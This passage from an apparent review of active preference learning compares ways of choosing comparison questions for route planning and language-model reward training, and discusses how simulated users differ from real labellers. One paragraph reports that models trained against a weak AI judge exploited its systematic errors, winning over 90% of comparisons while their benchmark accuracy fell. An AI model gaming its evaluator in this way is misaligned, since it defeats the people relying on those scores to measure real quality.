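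CRED draws several different sets of weights from its current belief, plans the best route under each, then looks for the pair of routes with the highest information gain. Two routes that are each best under some set of weights are more likely to expose a real trade-off than two random ones. An outer search changes the map, for example by turning gravel into grass, and repeats the process to find the map that allows the most informative question.

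Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users whose utility was linear, on a 15 × 15 grid with four kinds of terrain and on a street network. The learner assumed logistic errors, but the researchers do not report how often the simulated users erred. CRED settled on nearly correct rewards within about 15 questions, while the next-best method took about 25 in the runs where it succeeded. That method also used information gain to choose questions, but it chose from routes generated by random movements. The reduction of about 40% in the number of questions therefore measures the benefit of having better routes to choose from, and doesn't show how much choosing questions by information gain improves on asking them at random.

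On new grid maps, the routes planned with CRED's learned weights fell short of the best possible reward by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for the best alternative. On new street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both parts of the method seem necessary. On the grid, the shortfall was 4.5% when the method planned routes for different possible weights without changing the map, and 4.8% when it changed the map but planned only for the average weights, with some random steps.

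Simulated users judge imaginary maps as reliably as real ones, but people may judge them less reliably, for the same reasons that they find invented flats hard to judge. The study does not test a case in which imaginary maps cause more errors, and it does not compare noise levels.

### Language models

For language models, the learner usually chooses from a large pool of possible answer pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two rules based on D-optimal design, which scores a batch of pairs as a whole, performed best and most consistently.

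D-optimal design requires a linear utility function. A neural reward model is not linear overall, but its last layer computes a weighted sum of features produced by the earlier layers, so Shen and colleagues treat those features as fixed and apply the linear theory to the last layer alone. The rule then favours pairs whose features differ in varied ways and whose outcome isn't obvious. Shen and colleagues point out that comparing a world chess champion with a beginner reveals little about the ability of either.

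Finding the best batch exactly is impossible in practice, since there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 pairs from 10,000. Shen and colleagues instead estimate how much the total information would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. Worked out for a single pair, the estimate is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × Δᵀ M⁻¹ Δ,

where p is the predicted probability of one of the answers, Δ is the difference in features and M is the total information in the whole pool. The score is high if the answer is uncertain and the pair tests a trade-off that few others in the pool test. It takes only one calculation per pair, but it doesn't fall when the learner has already picked a similar pair, so a batch can still contain near-duplicates.

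They also found that comparing answers to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient, presumably because it links texts that would otherwise be unconnected. However, people may find it harder to compare a good poem with an average essay than to compare two poems.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) compares four methods of choosing the pairs used to train a language model, and scores the resulting answers with reward models trained on human preferences. APLP, one of the existing methods, did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. A method that works for one model may therefore need testing again before use on another.

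In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting the learner choose which pairs of answers to compare instead of drawing them at random. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The models produced new answers throughout training, and AI judges, not people, compared them. With Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, the trained model beat its starting version in about 50–60% of comparisons under either method. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, choosing pairs did worse than drawing them at random.

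Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. Another explanation is that they tested a poor rule. It first selects the prompts on which the model's answers are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Under the logistic model, answers to pairs with very different rewards carry little information. They acknowledge that they tested only this one rule, so the kind of design that Shen and colleagues recommend might still help.

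Choosing pairs made some runs more stable. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection reduced accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because performance collapsed in some runs. With chosen pairs, average accuracy changed by less than half a point. The advantage was much smaller for the other two models in that comparison, and it never came with a meaningful increase in how often judges preferred the trained model.

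Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with chosen pairs as with random ones. If a round with random pairs takes one minute and an AI judge labels them at once, extending the round to 20 minutes is hard to justify. The extra 19 minutes matters little if people then spend a day labeling the pairs, and *ActiveDPO* makes this argument for accepting the extra computation.

These experiments compare selection rules and do not vary noise at set levels. Oh and colleagues used judges of very different quality, but a weaker judge's mistakes are not always random and can follow a pattern that the model learns to exploit. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. More answers from the same judge would not correct such a mistake. In the GPT-5 experiments, the same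 family of models labelled the pairs and scored the results, so any mistake those models share would count as a success.

In the scaling study described earlier, reward models followed much the same trend with and without random errors. But the models in that study didn't choose their comparisons, so the results don't show how errors would affect a learner that does.

### What simulated users leave out

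Real people disagree with one another more often than many simulated users make mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time, roughly as often as the people in the small retest repeated their own answers. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong 21% of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect different tastes, so the real error rate is probably lower. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula for repeated questions, a learner needs nearly twice as many answers when the error rate is 21% as when it is 10%.

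Such disagreement also limits how well anyone can measure success. A model that predicted the true preferences perfectly would match a labeller with a 21% error rate only 79% of the time. Park and Collins can aim for 10% error because they know their simulated users' true utilities. For real users, they recommend basing the target on how reliable their preferences are.

The form of the errors is a more serious limitation, because simulated users usually err in the way the learner expects. Zhou and Biyik's users follow the same logistic formula that their learners use. Park and Collins's users follow a Gaussian model and their learner uses a logistic one, but the two are almost indistinguishable in practice, and the learner is given the size of the noise when it scores possible questions. Park and Collins tested users whose utility functions have a different shape from the ones the learner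 assumes, but they did not run a similar test for the form of the errors. Across four families of utility functions, prediction error after 1,000 questions stayed between 6.4% and 7.7%.

This matters when people click carelessly. The noise in their simulation corresponds to a logistic model with β of about 60, which gives a wrong answer at a gap of 0.16 a probability of about 1 in 15,000. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the real rate is at least 1 in 20. A learner that uses the first figure would tend to change its estimate of the person's values instead of attributing a wrong answer to a mistake. The simulation does not test this case.

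Simulated users also don't get tired, remember their last answer or struggle with strange options, so simulations can hide both advantages and disadvantages of active learning. No simulation could have established, for example, that people find questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

Zhou and Biyik ran one test with real people's answers, using existing labels from crowd workers for the same 12 control tasks. None of the five methods predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think the workers probably differed in their preferences, which a model of a single person can't represent. The workers' errors may also have departed from the logistic model. Pooled labels can't distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing between them would require a study in which each person answers both chosen and random questions,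 some of them more than once.
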